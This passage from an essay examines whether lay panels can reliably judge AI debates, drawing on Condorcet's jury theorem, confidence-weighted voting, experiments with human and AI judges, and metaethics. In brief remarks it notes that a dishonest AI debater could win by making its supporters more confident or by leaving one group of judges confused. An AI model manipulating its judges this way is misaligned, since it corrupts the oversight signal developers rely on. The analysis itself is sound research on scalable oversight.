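The observed figure has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 51 to 73 per cent, so it is compatible with independence, with strong dependence, and with no benefit from voting. An experiment would need more than 600 panels to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference between 61.3 and 66.7 per cent.

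The experiment is even less informative about how correlated the judges' errors are. In the opinion-leader model, a correlation of 0.2 lowers the accuracy of a panel of three by only about two points. Carro and colleagues treat individual answers before discussion as independent because the judges had not interacted, but judges of the same debate read the same transcript.

### Weighting votes by competence

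A majority vote treats all judges alike. If an organiser knows how competent each judge is, a weighted vote is more accurate. Suppose that judges vote independently and that both answers are equally likely beforehand. A vote for answer A by a judge with competence *p* multiplies the odds in favour of A by *p*/(1 − *p*), and a vote for B divides them by the same amount. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the best rule adds up the weights on each side and chooses the heavier one. Each judge's weight is

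$$w = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The economists Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush showed in 1982 that this rule is optimal. A judge who is right half the time gets a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight. A judge's weight doesn't depend on who else is on the panel.

Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei (2025), in *Who Reviews The Reviewers?*, give an example with five voters whose competences are 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9. The optimal rule gives their votes weights of about 0.41, 0.41, 0.41, 0.85 and 2.2. The best voter outweighs the other four combined, so the rule always follows that voter and is right 90 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for a simple majority.

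The weights need not be exact. Abramowitz and colleagues also consider an assessor who is right only 60 per cent of the time and rates each voter by how often the two would agree. The assessor greatly underrates the best voter, but the weighted vote is still right 89.8 per cent of the time. The vote stays accurate because the assessor ranks the voters in the correct order, and small errors in the weights rarely change which side wins.

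In a panel chosen by lot, every seat has the same competence before the draw, so equal weights are best until the organiser learns something about the individual judges. The simplest approach is to ask how confident they are. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, judges reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 for 27.6 per cent of the judgments in the pool, and 75 per cent of these were correct. About 56 per cent of the remaining judgments must then have been correct. The formula gives the confident judges a weight of 1.10 and the others a weight of 0.24, so one confident judge should outvote two hesitant ones. If the judges were independent, this rule would raise the accuracy of a panel of three from about 67 to 70 per cent.

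Carro and colleagues used a cruder weighted vote in their experiment, with each judge's stated confidence as the weight. A lone dissenter could win only by being more confident than the other two members combined, so a judge at 90 could not outvote two judges at 50. After the debate, the weighted vote was right in 47 of the 72 panels and the simple majority in 45. The weighted vote was also ahead by two panels before the debate, so debate produced the same gain under both rules. A two-panel difference is too small to show that weighting helped.

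### When confidence misleads

Confidence is a good substitute for competence only if judges are more confident when they are right. The psychologist Asher Koriat found that people are more confident in answers that most others would also choose, whether those answers are right or wrong. Letting the more confident of two people decide therefore improves accuracy on questions that most people get right and reduces it on questions that most people get wrong. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that confidence can reflect an opinion's popularity.

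Suppose that 60 per cent of judges vote for the answer that a debate favours, and half of them are very confident. Of the 40 per cent who vote against it, only a quarter are very confident. If one very confident judge can outvote two others, a panel of three is right with the following probabilities:

| | Simple majority | Confidence-weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Debate favours the correct answer | 65% | 70% |
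| Debate favours the wrong answer | 35% | 30% |

Here, weighting votes by confidence has the same effect as adding judges. It makes the panel more likely to choose whichever answer the debate favours, so it helps only if more debates favour the right answer than a wrong one. It also lets a dishonest debater improve its chances by making its supporters more certain, even if it persuades nobody new.

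In the same study, Carro and colleagues gave each AI judge a true or a false general belief about the topic. The AI judges were about 10 points more confident in answers that matched their assigned belief, but only 3.5 points more confident in correct answers. Those with false beliefs were less confident when they answered correctly than when they answered incorrectly. The human judges showed no such reversal overall, but Carro and colleagues did not test whether it appears on the questions that most people get wrong.

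### Larger panels of AI models

AI judges are cheap enough to test in large numbers. Carro and colleagues compared panels of three and seven AI judges. Most panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, but the diverse panels used five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and each judge had a different demographic profile.

| Procedure | 3 judges | 7 judges |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, identical judges | 53.8% | 56.3% |
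| Confidence-weighted vote, identical judges | 55.3% | 62.1% |
| Discussion, identical judges | 50.0% | 48.1% |
| Discussion, diverse judges | 63.1% | 64.3% |

The first two rows give the accuracy of the panel's verdict, and the last two give the accuracy of individual judges after discussion. None of the differences between three and seven judges was statistically significant. Carro and colleagues conclude that the extra judges are hard to justify.

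This is weak evidence against larger panels in general, because the design left little room for improvement. The researchers assigned the true belief to most judges in half of the panels and the false belief to most judges in the other half, always by a margin of one judge. The judges mostly kept to these beliefs. Panels of three using majority voting were right 95.5 per cent of the time when most members had the true belief and 12.1 per cent when most had the false one. Overall, a typical judge was right about half the time, and Condorcet's theorem also predicts that extra judges will not help when *p* = 0.5.

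### Should judges discuss the debate before voting?

If judges discuss a debate before voting in secret, the discussion is a common cause of their votes, like the transcript. The votes can remain independent conditional on the transcript and the discussion, but they lose some unconditional independence because one remark can sway every judge. The discussion can still be worthwhile if it makes each judge more competent.

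Suppose one judge in five notices a decisive flaw in the false debater's case, and the rest guess. Each judge is then right 60 per cent of the time, and a majority of three who vote without talking is right 65 per cent of the time. If the three talk first, and everyone recognises the flaw once somebody points it out, the panel is right 74 per cent of the time. This is because there is a 49 per cent chance that at least one of them notices the flaw, and if nobody does, they guess as before. The benefit depends on the others recognising a good argument. If one judge in five instead came away with a convincing but false objection to the true answer, discussion would spread that just as efficiently.

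Discussion also helps less when judges know the same things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes discussion as sharing sources, such as information and ways of reasoning, which makes each person's sources more varied but the group's members more alike. Judges of an AI debate have all read the same transcript, so they can share only what they noticed in it and what they already knew.

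Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017) provide the best-known evidence in favour of discussion in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates outperforms the wisdom of large crowds*. They asked 5,180 people at a live event to estimate eight quantities, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. The participants then formed groups of five and had one minute to agree on an answer to each of four of the questions. Everyone then answered all eight again.

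The average of four group answers had 49 per cent less error than the average of 1,400 individual first answers. Individuals' own answers had 31 per cent less error after the discussion. Error fell by less than 3 per cent on the questions that groups had not discussed, so merely answering again does not explain the improvement. In a second experiment with 100 people, participants said that sharing arguments and reasoning together had contributed most to their agreement.

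The study by Navajas and colleagues is limited evidence about a single panel judging AI debates, because groups' answers beat the average of their members' first answers only when at least three groups were combined. One group's answer was no more accurate than the average of five individual answers, and two groups' answers were no better than ten individual ones. Discussion made people within a group more alike but made the groups differ more from each other, so their errors could cancel out when combined. A single panel has no other groups to cancel its errors.

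The questions also had numerical answers. People who disagree about a number can compromise on one in between, but people judging a debate have to choose one side's answer. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021), in *The Crowd Classification Problem*, argue that this difference reverses the usual advice about exchanging information. On a yes/no question, people in the majority seldom change their minds and people in the minority often do, so the majority usually grows whether or not it is right. Using a new dataset and three earlier ones, they found that groups that began with the wrong answer became less accurate after exchanging information, even though their members agreed more.

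Their model also shows when a minority can prevail. Let Π be the share of the group in the initial majority, and let *R* be the average influence of a minority member divided by that of a majority member. The majority tends to grow as long as

$$\frac{\Pi}{1-\Pi} > R$$

In a panel of three split two to one, the dissenter must be more than twice as influential as each of the others to overturn the majority. In a panel of 11 split seven to four, the dissenters must on average be more than 1.75 times as influential. Discussion therefore corrects a wrong majority only if the people who are right are much more persuasive than those who are wrong, or if others listen to them more.

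Exchanging estimates before voting does not solve the problem. Becker and colleagues imagine a committee deciding whether to buy software for $100,000 or build it. Building would in fact cost less. Discussion lowers the committee's average estimate of the cost of building from $132,500 to $120,000, which is closer to the truth, but the share voting to buy rises from 60 to 80 per cent. They conclude that groups that must decide by voting are most accurate when members stay independent.

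A growing majority does not change a single panel's verdict, but it can make the vote look like much stronger evidence than it is. If seven of 11 judges favour an answer and three of the other four join them after a discussion, the same answer wins by ten votes to one. If developers reward a debater according to its share of the votes, the discussion raises the reward from 64 to 91 per cent of the maximum, even though nobody has learned more about the question.

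### What happened when judges discussed AI debates

Carro and colleagues used the format of Navajas's study with 127 people who had just read a debate. Groups of two to four met in an online chat room, where a neutral coordinator encouraged everyone to take part and ended the session after three to ten minutes. Participants did not have to agree, and each gave an individual answer afterwards.

The share of correct answers fell from 63.0 per cent before the discussion to 62.2 per cent after it. Only 13 people changed their answers, six from wrong to right and seven from right to wrong. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the change runs from about −6 to +5 percentage points, and it would be wider if people in the same room tended to switch together. The experiment therefore rules out a large benefit but not a small one. The participants' average confidence rose from 65.8 to 71.1 after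 the discussion, even though their accuracy did not improve.

These results fit neither prediction well. The discussions did not bring the improvement that Navajas and colleagues found for numerical estimates, but they did not noticeably increase wrong majorities either. The judges had already read three rounds of argument for each side, so perhaps few had anything to add in the chat rooms.

In another condition, each participant discussed the debate with two AI models, which argued for different statements. Participants did not know who or what they were talking to. Their accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent. Nine people switched to the right answer and six to the wrong one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

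Discussion had a clearer effect on AI judges, and it resembled the process Becker and colleagues describe. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answers 25.1 per cent of the time, compared with 8.2 per cent for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the rates were 53.8 and 5.1 per cent. In panels that did not have to agree, minority judges who were right gave up their answer more often (25.8 per cent) than those who were wrong adopted the right one (17.7 per cent).

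Requiring consensus lowered the panels' accuracy from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. Part of this fall may come from the scoring, because 4.1 per cent of the panels failed to agree and Carro and colleagues counted them as wrong.

Discussion did help diverse panels of seven, whose members' accuracy rose from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. Judges in the minority who were wrong adopted the right answer 27.8 per cent of the time, while those who were right gave it up only 11.1 per cent of the time. The researchers varied the underlying models and the demographic profiles together, so they cannot tell which made the difference. They also did not test voting without discussion in diverse panels. A lay panel drawn by lot is diverse in a different way from a mixture of AI models, and the chat-room discussions among people produced no comparable gain.

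## Do questions of value have a correct answer for a panel to find?

Carro and colleagues had marked one statement in each debate as true, so they could count how often their panels were right. For many questions that developers might put to citizens, nobody can mark the correct answer in this way. Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to talk to patients, and a woman with dementia asks it every evening when her husband will visit, although he died years ago. One debater argues that an AI system should sometimes deceive a patient for the patient's own good, the other argues that it never should, and a lay panel votes.

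The judges might agree on every fact about the woman and still disagree about the answer. Condorcet's theorem concerns the probability that a majority is correct, so it applies to this vote only if one of the answers is correct.

### The kind of fact the theorem needs

In a jury theorem, the correct answer is a variable *s*, each judge's vote is a variable *v*, and a judge is right when *v* equals *s*. The proof works whether *s* comes from a physical measurement or a moral principle. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the condition that whatever makes an answer correct must not depend on the group's size, its discussion or how it counts votes.

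If "correct" meant whichever answer suits the values of most people on the panel, the correct answer could change as the panel grew. Suppose two of three judges have values that favour comforting lies, so "sometimes" is correct. If two people with the opposite values join, "never" becomes correct. Comparing the accuracy of the two panels would be meaningless, because each would have its own correct answer.

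A similar problem arises if the judges have no standard beforehand and create one by talking. A different discussion would have made a different answer correct, so no discussion could mislead them. And if the verdict itself makes an answer correct, as a club's vote settles its dress code, then every verdict is correct. One judge is then as reliable as a thousand, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer a larger panel.

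The wording of a question can determine whether it has the kind of correct answer the theorem requires. Dietrich and Spiekermann use the 2016 referendum on British membership of the European Union as an example. Asking voters whether they "prefer" to remain invites them to state a preference, whereas asking whether membership is "better for the UK" invites a judgment that could be mistaken. The ballot paper asked what the UK "should" do, which could mean either.

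Judges may also interpret the "should" in the hospital question differently. Some may vote on what they would want for their own mother, some on what most patients would accept, and others on what is morally right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that in politics, this kind of ambiguity is often a bigger problem than the absence of a correct answer. An organiser could remove the ambiguity by asking whether most people, if asked before they fell ill, would consent to such deception. The organiser could then check the answer with a survey, but the panel would no longer be deciding the moral question.

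Where there may be no correct choice, Shapley and Grofman, in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy*, propose counting as correct whatever an infinitely large electorate would choose by majority vote. For a lay panel, that is the choice of most of the population. A judge drawn by lot is then competent by definition, because a random person is more likely than not to belong to the majority. If 55 per cent of the population would vote for "sometimes" after reading the debate, a panel of 101 gives the same verdict 84 per cent of the time. This measures how reliably the panel reflects popular opinion, which could still be wrong about the woman in the hospital.

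### What each view of morality implies

Metaethics is the philosophical study of what moral claims mean and whether any are true. Its main positions have different consequences for the theorem.

| View | What makes a moral answer correct | Does it give the theorem a correctness fact? |
|---|---|---|
| Moral realism | Moral facts that hold whatever anyone thinks | Yes |
| Constructivism | A standard that people have agreed on, or would agree on under suitable conditions | Yes, if the standard is settled before the vote |
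| Relativism | The standards of a particular person or culture | Only for judges who share a standard |
| Expressivism | Moral claims express attitudes, and calling one correct endorses it | Disputed |
| Error theory | Nothing | No |

Moral realism fits the theorem's assumption of a correct answer most easily. If deceiving the woman is wrong in the way a sum can be wrong, it stays wrong however many judges vote and whatever they say to each other. Realists still have to explain how people come to know such facts.

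Constructivists think that correct moral answers result from some process of reasoning or agreement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is also enough for the theorem, as long as the process happens before the panel decides. For instance, a society might already have settled that people may give up their right to the truth in advance. A panel could then be right or wrong about what this principle implies for the woman.

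Many constructivists use an imagined discussion in which everyone has equal time and aims at the common good. Estlund's *Democratic Authority* (2008) distinguishes two uses of this idea. The discussion may define what is right, or it may be a very good but fallible way of finding out. *The epistemic value of the democratic process* (2008) attributes the defining use to the philosopher Joshua Cohen, who holds, roughly, that what is right is whatever ideal democratic agents would agree on. Both uses are compatible with the theorem, because a real panel's vote does not change what imaginary people would conclude. The theorem is no longer useful only if the real discussion or vote defines what is right.

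Constructivism can still make it harder for a majority to find the answer. In one version, contractualism, a rule is acceptable only if none of the imagined participants would veto it. Estlund points out that real democratic procedures give nobody a veto, so they do not reliably protect the single victim of a cruel proposal. Eight of 11 judges could approve a rule that the deceived patient would have good reason to reject. Estlund thinks democratic procedures are likely to produce just decisions only if the participants tend to aim at justice.

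On a relativist view, a panel may have a correct answer to find if its judges all share one culture, but a national panel may not. Suppose that 60 per cent of the judges come from a culture whose standards allow comforting lies and 40 per cent from one whose standards forbid them. If all the judges apply their own standards perfectly, the vote splits 60 to 40 although nobody has made a mistake. Someone who applied Condorcet's theorem would wrongly conclude that about four judges in ten had erred, because the theorem assumes one correct answer for all voters.

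Expressivists hold that "deceiving her is wrong" expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, instead of describing a fact. Estlund argues that such views, which he calls noncognitivism, are compatible with truth in a minimal sense, even though they seem to leave nothing to be correct about. In this minimal sense, "deceiving her is wrong" is true if and only if deceiving her is wrong, so anyone who disapproves of the deception can also call the sentence true.

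Expressivism makes it less clear what competence means. We can check whether a judge is right about the supercomputer in Carro and colleagues' experiment, but an expressivist who says that a judge is right about the deception is sharing the judge's disapproval. An expressivist who says that lay judges are right about 60 per cent of questions of value would be agreeing with most of their attitudes. Philosophers disagree about whether the 60 per cent could also be the kind of probability that Condorcet's formula requires.

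Error theorists, such as J. L. Mackie in his 1977 book on ethics, think that moral claims are meant to describe objective moral facts and that no such facts exist. If they are right, neither debater is correct, and no panel of any size can be. Even if it follows that deceiving the woman is not wrong, because nothing is, "not wrong" would then be the correct answer in every such debate, including one about torture, and nobody would need a panel to find it.

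### The dispute over democracy

Political theorists have argued about whether questions put to a vote have correct answers since the economist Duncan Black rediscovered Condorcet's work. In *The Theory of Committees and Elections* (1958), Black accepted that one could imagine a test of whether a jury's verdict was right. He could imagine no such test for an election, so he thought the probability that a voter is right had no clear meaning there. By this distinction, an AI debate about a computer's speed resembles a trial, while one about the ethics of deceiving patients resembles an election.

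The main defence of an independent standard came in 1986, when *Ethics* published replies to the political scientist William Riker by Cohen and by Jules Coleman and John Ferejohn. Riker had argued that elections cannot reveal a popular will, partly because different voting methods can produce different winners from the same preferences. According to Schwartzberg's *Epistemic Democracy and Its Challenges* (2015), Cohen agreed that this would defeat anyone who defined the general will as whatever a majority procedure produces, but he thought that almost nobody did.

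Cohen proposed an epistemic interpretation of voting, in which votes express beliefs about what justice or the common good requires. It assumes that this standard does not depend on current opinion or on the result of the vote, so a majority can be mistaken. Coleman and Ferejohn likewise treated votes as possible evidence of the right policy, which means their reliability has to be investigated. These papers explain what an epistemic reading of a vote has to assume, but they do not show that a correct answer exists for any particular question of value.

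Estlund accepts that political decisions can be better or worse by an independent standard, but thinks the jury theorem "too shaky a basis" for democracy. He argues that civil rights campaigners usually believe the laws they support are just, and are not merely trying to win. If political nihilism, his name for the view that there is no such standard, were true, this motive would be deeply confused. Estlund admits that this isn't a decisive objection to nihilism, since the motive might really be confused.

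Estlund's own theory requires much less of voters than Condorcet's conclusion. Democratic procedures need only be better than a random choice, and better than other procedures that all reasonable points of view could accept. Laws can then have authority even when they are mistaken, as a jury's wrong verdict does. Gaus (2011), in *On seeking the truth (whatever that is) through democracy*, examined which truths this claim covers, how anyone could test it, and what mechanism is supposed to make democracy work. He found Estlund's considerations suggestive but not convincing.

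In her 2013 book, Hélène Landemore made a stronger claim for large, inclusive groups, arguing that their variety of perspectives and ways of solving problems makes them better at decisions than groups of cleverer but more similar people. A review discussed in Equality by Lot's *A review of Landemore's Democratic Reason* (2016) interprets her claim as covering correct answers about ends as well as means. The political theorist Russell Muirhead objected in 2014 that people do not look to politics for the right answer on many decisions. Politics is often about what counts as a problem, and the best response to a controversial question may be a balance between competing claims.

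Muirhead's objection applies to the hospital debate. The AI system could change the subject, ask the woman to talk about her husband, or call a nurse. Many judges might think one of these responses is better than lying or announcing the death, but debaters arguing for "sometimes" and "never" might not mention any of them.

Landemore replied to her critics partly by defending her decision to set aside fundamental disagreements about values. Setting them aside may be reasonable in a model of how societies solve practical problems, but those disagreements matter most here. *Politics Must Get it Right Sometimes* (2016) answers Muirhead differently, arguing that purely procedural theories of legitimacy fail, so any legitimacy democracy has must come partly from its potential to decide well.

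According to a speaker in the discussion published as *Epistemic Democracy and Its Critics*, a growing number of defenders of epistemic democracy avoid the word "truth" as too strong but still think that democracy produces better decisions. When there are two options, the better one can count as the correct one in the theorem, provided that it is better whatever the panel decides. If the options are equally good, there is no correct answer for the panel to find.

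### Are people right about moral questions more often than not?

Even if moral facts exist, the theorem also requires judges to be more likely to be right than wrong about them. The AI debate experiments measured accuracy on factual claims, so they cannot show that judges meet this condition.

Ancient Athens gives some reason to doubt that a panel would find the correct answer to a question of value. It chose its juries by lot from male citizens, often several hundred at a time. If slavery is wrong, a jury asked about it would almost certainly have given the wrong verdict, and a larger jury would have been even more certain to. The jurors had grown up with the same laws, customs and religion, and had the same interest in slavery. These were common causes of error, as a misleading transcript is in an AI debate. Selection by lot could not remove them, because nearly everyone eligible shared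 them, and the enslaved people who had most reason to disagree were not eligible.

Doctors have changed their minds about a question similar to the hospital example. In a 1961 survey by the psychiatrist Donald Oken, about 90 per cent of the doctors who replied preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. When Dennis Novack and colleagues used the same questionnaire in the late 1970s, 97 per cent preferred to tell them. A panel of 101 doctors would almost certainly have voted for concealment in 1961 and for honesty in the late 1970s. Cancer treatment had improved in the meantime, so the right answer may have changed too, but if it had not, one of the two majorities was wrong.

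Dietrich's argument that people who are usually wrong would notice and reverse their judgments is weaker for moral questions than for factual ones. A collapsing bridge exposes an engineer's mistake, but a mistaken moral belief may never have a consequence that exposes it, or the people who hold it may not see the consequence as a sign of error.

Tendency to competence gives defenders of the theorem a better reply, since it allows a population to be badly wrong about some questions if it is right often enough about others. People agree on many moral questions, such as whether a nurse may steal from patients, and may well be right about most of them. Defenders can also point out that societies eventually recognised slavery as wrong, which suggests that people can correct even shared errors.

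These replies are less convincing for the questions a panel would actually receive, which would be more contested than whether nurses may steal. Estlund makes a similar point about politics, that factual errors and prejudice might outweigh voters' competence on matters contested enough to need a vote. The abolition of slavery is reassuring only if present opinion is right, which is what the panel is supposed to test.

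Estlund's example of Democrats and Republicans in the US Congress adds a mathematical limit. If two parties always vote against each other, one is right whenever the other is wrong, so they cannot both be right more than half the time. The same holds for citizens divided into two moral outlooks, one that puts honesty first and one that puts comfort first, if each outlook always votes as a bloc against the other. Let *b* be the larger bloc's share of the population and *c* the share of debates in which it is right. The average competence is then

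$$\bar p = bc + (1-b)(1-c) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(2b-1)(2c-1)$$

If citizens split into two blocs that always disagree about which side is right, their average competence is above one half only when the larger bloc is also the more reliable one. For example, if the larger bloc contains 60 per cent of citizens and is right in 70 per cent of debates, average competence is 0.54. Condorcet's formula would give a randomly drawn panel of 101 a 79 per cent chance of being right, but the actual chance is 69 per cent, because the panel almost always follows the larger bloc, even when that bloc is wrong. If the larger bloc is right in only 30 per cent of debates, the panel is right in 31 per cent.

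Some philosophers compare moral questions to mathematical ones, which careful thought can settle without new evidence. If they are right, the ideal reading of a debate in Dietrich and List's model would always be correct, and the ceiling on a panel's reliability would rise to 100 per cent. But a panel approaches that ceiling only if its judges tend to agree with the ideal reading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a group can fail to recognise the answer to a mathematical question even when logical facts fix it, and the example of slavery makes it doubtful that judges would tend to agree with the ideal reading on moral questions.

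Discussion may help if people recognise a good moral argument when they hear one. Estlund hopes they do, and gives the example of blind men who each touch a different part of an elephant. Asked separately whether the animal is an elephant, each would sensibly say no, and so would their majority. By talking, they could work out what it is. Landemore mentions the Wason task, a logic puzzle that people typically get wrong about 90 per cent of the time. Once someone explains the solution, they recognise it as correct about 95 per cent of the time. It is uncertain whether moral arguments can be as convincing. Opponents of slavery had good arguments long before most of their listeners accepted them.

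### Separating facts from values

Many questions of value also depend on facts. In the hospital case, a judge might answer "sometimes" because they believe that a comforting lie would spare the woman distress and that sparing her distress can justify a lie. A survey of patients could test the first belief, whatever one thinks about ethics. Condorcet's theorem may therefore apply to it even if it doesn't apply to the second.

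An organiser could ask the panel to vote on each belief separately and derive the answer from the results, but that answer may contradict the one the same judges would give directly. Suppose three judges all agree that the lie is acceptable only if both beliefs are true.

| | Would a lie spare her distress? | Can that justify a lie? | May the system deceive her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
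| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, yet the majority accepts both reasons for the lie but rejects the lie itself. Legal theorists call this the doctrinal paradox because it can occur when a court's judges vote on the parts of a legal test.

If both parts have correct answers, we can use the theorem to compare the two procedures. Suppose each of 11 judges has a 65 per cent chance of being right about each part, and all these judgments are independent. The table shows how often the panel reaches the right answer about the lie.

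| What is true | Votes on the parts | One vote on the whole |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 72% | 30% |
| One part | 87% | 98% |
| Neither part | 98% | almost 100% |

When both parts are true, a judge recognises both only 0.65² ≈ 42 per cent of the time, so most judges reject a justified lie. In this case, adding judges makes a vote on the whole less reliable. A panel of 101 is right about 6 per cent of the time if it votes on the whole, and almost every time if it votes on each part. When either part is false, voting on the whole is more reliable than voting on the parts, because a judge who mistakenly accepts a false part often doubts the other part and so still rejects the lie.

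These figures hold only if the judges are equally competent on both parts and have no other way of judging the conclusion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which procedure finds the truth more often depends roughly on whether people are better at judging the parts or the conclusion. A judge with long experience of caring for relatives might reliably sense that a lie would be cruel without being able to say which premise is false.

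Voting on the parts has another advantage if questions of value lack correct answers. The organiser can treat the vote about distress as evidence about the facts and report the vote about justification only as the judges' opinion. With a single vote on the whole, nobody can tell how much of the judges' disagreement is about facts. A developer who used that verdict as a training signal would not know whether the winning debater had informed the judges about dementia or appealed to their values.

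The division is not always clear. Whether a soothing but evasive reply counts as deception depends partly on what the word means and partly on what matters in honesty. Two organisers could reasonably divide the hospital question in different ways, and their choice can decide the result. In the example with three judges, the debater who defends the lie wins if the panel votes on the parts but loses if it votes on the whole.

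The opponent can also gain by adding conditions. Suppose this debater persuades the judges that a lie is acceptable only if no truthful reply would comfort the woman just as well. Even if all three conditions hold, a judge who is right about each one 65 per cent of the time accepts all three only 27 per cent of the time, so a single vote on whether the lie is acceptable is even more likely to go against it.

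## If there is no shared correct answer, what does a majority verdict show?

Suppose 101 judges read the hospital debate, and 56 of them vote that an AI system should sometimes deceive a patient for the patient's own good. If no answer is correct for everyone, the vote cannot be evidence for such an answer. It may still be a good estimate of what the public would think after the same debate. It may also indicate which answer fits most people's own values, or be a fair way to settle a disagreement. These claims rest on different premises, and all of them become harder to defend if the debate changes the values the judges started with.

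### The panel as a sample

A lay panel is a small opinion poll of people who have read a debate. Shapley and Grofman's proposal implies that the "correct" answer is the one most citizens would choose after reading the same transcript. Under that definition, the panel automatically meets the competence premise.

Independence also holds almost exactly. Drawing one citizen slightly changes who is left for the next draw, but in a population of 50 million the resulting correlation is only about −0.00000002. The shared transcript makes judges err together on factual questions, but it does no harm here because the target also depends on the transcript, so a slanted debate moves the panel and the population in the same direction.

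Condorcet's formula therefore applies, and the table shows how often a panel gives the same answer as most of the population.

| Citizens on the majority side | 11 judges | 101 judges | 1,001 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 53% | 58% | 74% |
| 55% | 63% | 84% | almost 100% |
| 60% | 75% | 98% | almost 100% |

The vote count is more informative than the winner's name. With 101 judges, the 95 per cent margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, so a vote of 56 to 45 is compatible with anything from 46 to 65 per cent support among citizens.

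None of this is evidence about which answer is morally right. On factual questions, we can check whether the majority is correct. In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, most people who began with a wrong general belief still chose the false statement after a debate, so a large panel of them would accurately reflect the views of a mistaken population. Answers to questions of value can't be checked this way, so if a debate misled the whole population, it would mislead the panel too, and nobody would notice.

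The estimate also covers only one transcript. Other debaters might have mentioned the nurse who could sit with the woman, and the population might then have voted differently. Adding judges who read the same transcript does not show how much the verdict depends on that transcript.

### Judging by one's own values

Perhaps each person has a right answer that depends on what they care about, even if no answer is right for everyone. *What Should the Voter Know* describes a version of this idea from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who thought voters should ask which candidate would produce better results "from my point of view". If every voter knew the true answer, the majority would get the better result by its own members' standards.

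Judges can be wrong about such questions by voting against their own values. For example, a judge who cares most about sparing the woman distress may believe a debater's false claim that patients with dementia always see through a lie, and so vote for "never".

The political scientist Nicholas Miller extended Condorcet's theorem to this case in 1986. As Miller (1994), in *Individual Errors and Collective Performance*, restates the result, a voter's "true" interest is the preference that the voter would have if completely informed, and competence is the probability of voting for it. Let *M* be the share of citizens whom one answer suits better, with *M* above one half, and let *p* be everyone's competence. That answer attracts the members of the majority who vote correctly and the members of the minority who vote by mistake for the other side:

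$$M^* = pM + (1-p)(1-M)$$

Rearranging gives

$$M^* - \tfrac12 = 2\left(p-\tfrac12\right)\left(M-\tfrac12\right)$$

If *p* is above one half, the majority's answer still gets more than half the votes, but its lead shrinks. With *M* = 0.6 and *p* = 0.7, it gets 54 per cent of the votes. A panel of 11 drawn by lot then chooses it 61 per cent of the time, a panel of 101 does so 79 per cent of the time, and a panel of 1,001 about 99 per cent. Miller says the group becomes more reliable than its average member only above a certain size, which in this example is a little over 40 judges.

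The two sides need not be equally competent. If the majority's average competence is $p_1$ and the minority's is $p_2$, the majority's answer is still ahead as long as

$$M\left(p_1-\tfrac12\right) > (1-M)\left(p_2-\tfrac12\right)$$

Suppose that "sometimes" suits 60 per cent of citizens, who recognise this 55 per cent of the time, while "never" suits the other 40 per cent, who recognise it 80 per cent of the time. "Sometimes" then gets only 41 per cent of the votes. Miller concludes that unequal information threatens a group's performance more than generally low information does. A debater could exploit this by making one group's interests clear to its members and leaving the other group confused.

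According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Miller's theorem and a related one by Christian List and Kai Spiekermann (2016) are conjectures. A panel drawn by lot is simpler because its target can be the answer that suits most of the population, and that answer stays the same as the panel grows. Each randomly drawn judge then has the same chance, *M\**, of voting for that answer, so Condorcet's original proof applies if the judges vote independently.

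That independence holds only for a given debate, so misleading debates still limit a panel's reliability, even when each judge has a separate correct answer. Suppose 70 per cent of debates give judges a competence of 0.65 about their own values and 30 per cent give them 0.35. The answer that is correct for most judges then gets 53 per cent of the votes after the first kind of debate and 47 per cent after the second, so a very large panel chooses it only 70 per cent of the time.

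Miller's evidence on conflicting preferences comes from American election surveys in 1984 and 1988. For each of several issues, he simulated a referendum, in which people voted on the issue itself, and an election, in which they voted for the candidate whose position seemed closer to their own. The results differed little, so mistakes about the candidates mostly cancelled out. But he took people's opinions on the issues as given, so he did not test whether they judged their own values correctly.

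### How much people care

A vote does not measure how strongly people care. Suppose 60 of every 100 citizens slightly prefer "sometimes" and the other 40 prefer "never" three times as strongly. If each mild preference counts as +1 and each strong one as −3, the average is −0.6. The majority favours "sometimes", but "never" produces more total welfare.

In *Condorcet Meets Bentham*, Pivato (2014) proves that a majority chooses the option with more total welfare exactly when the median and the mean of these numbers have the same sign. The signs always match if the mean is more than one standard deviation from zero. In the example, the mean is only 0.6 from zero and the standard deviation is about 2, so a match is not guaranteed.

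Pivato also proves that in a large population the two standards almost certainly agree if individual preferences are independent draws from certain distributions, such as the normal distribution. In his example with seven options and 10,000 voters, they agree at least 97.5 per cent of the time. The hospital question may not fit this model, because a minority that has cared for relatives with dementia might feel far more strongly than everyone else. Such a lopsided distribution can make the mean differ from the median.

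Turnout in an election can reflect how strongly people feel. *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* considers an election in which 90 per cent of people favour one option and the other 10 per cent feel at least nine times as strongly about the alternative. If voting is voluntary and takes some effort, the minority votes at at least nine times the majority's rate in large elections, and its option wins. Every member of a lay panel votes, so turnout cannot reflect strength of feeling there.

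An organiser could instead ask the judges to rate how much each answer matters to them. Pivato (2013), in *Statistical utilitarianism*, proves that averaging such ratings can find an option close to the best in total welfare, even with large errors in people's ratings and uncertainty about how to compare different people's welfare. However, the errors must be independent and average zero, and they won't average zero if a debate leads everyone to overestimate the woman's distress.

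Pivato's result also guarantees little for a small panel. In his example, 600,000 voters are enough for a 99 per cent chance of choosing an option whose welfare falls short of the best by at most 1.1 per cent of the possible range. For 101 people, his formula guarantees only a 41 per cent chance of coming within 11 per cent. This bound is cautious, so a group of that size might do much better in practice.

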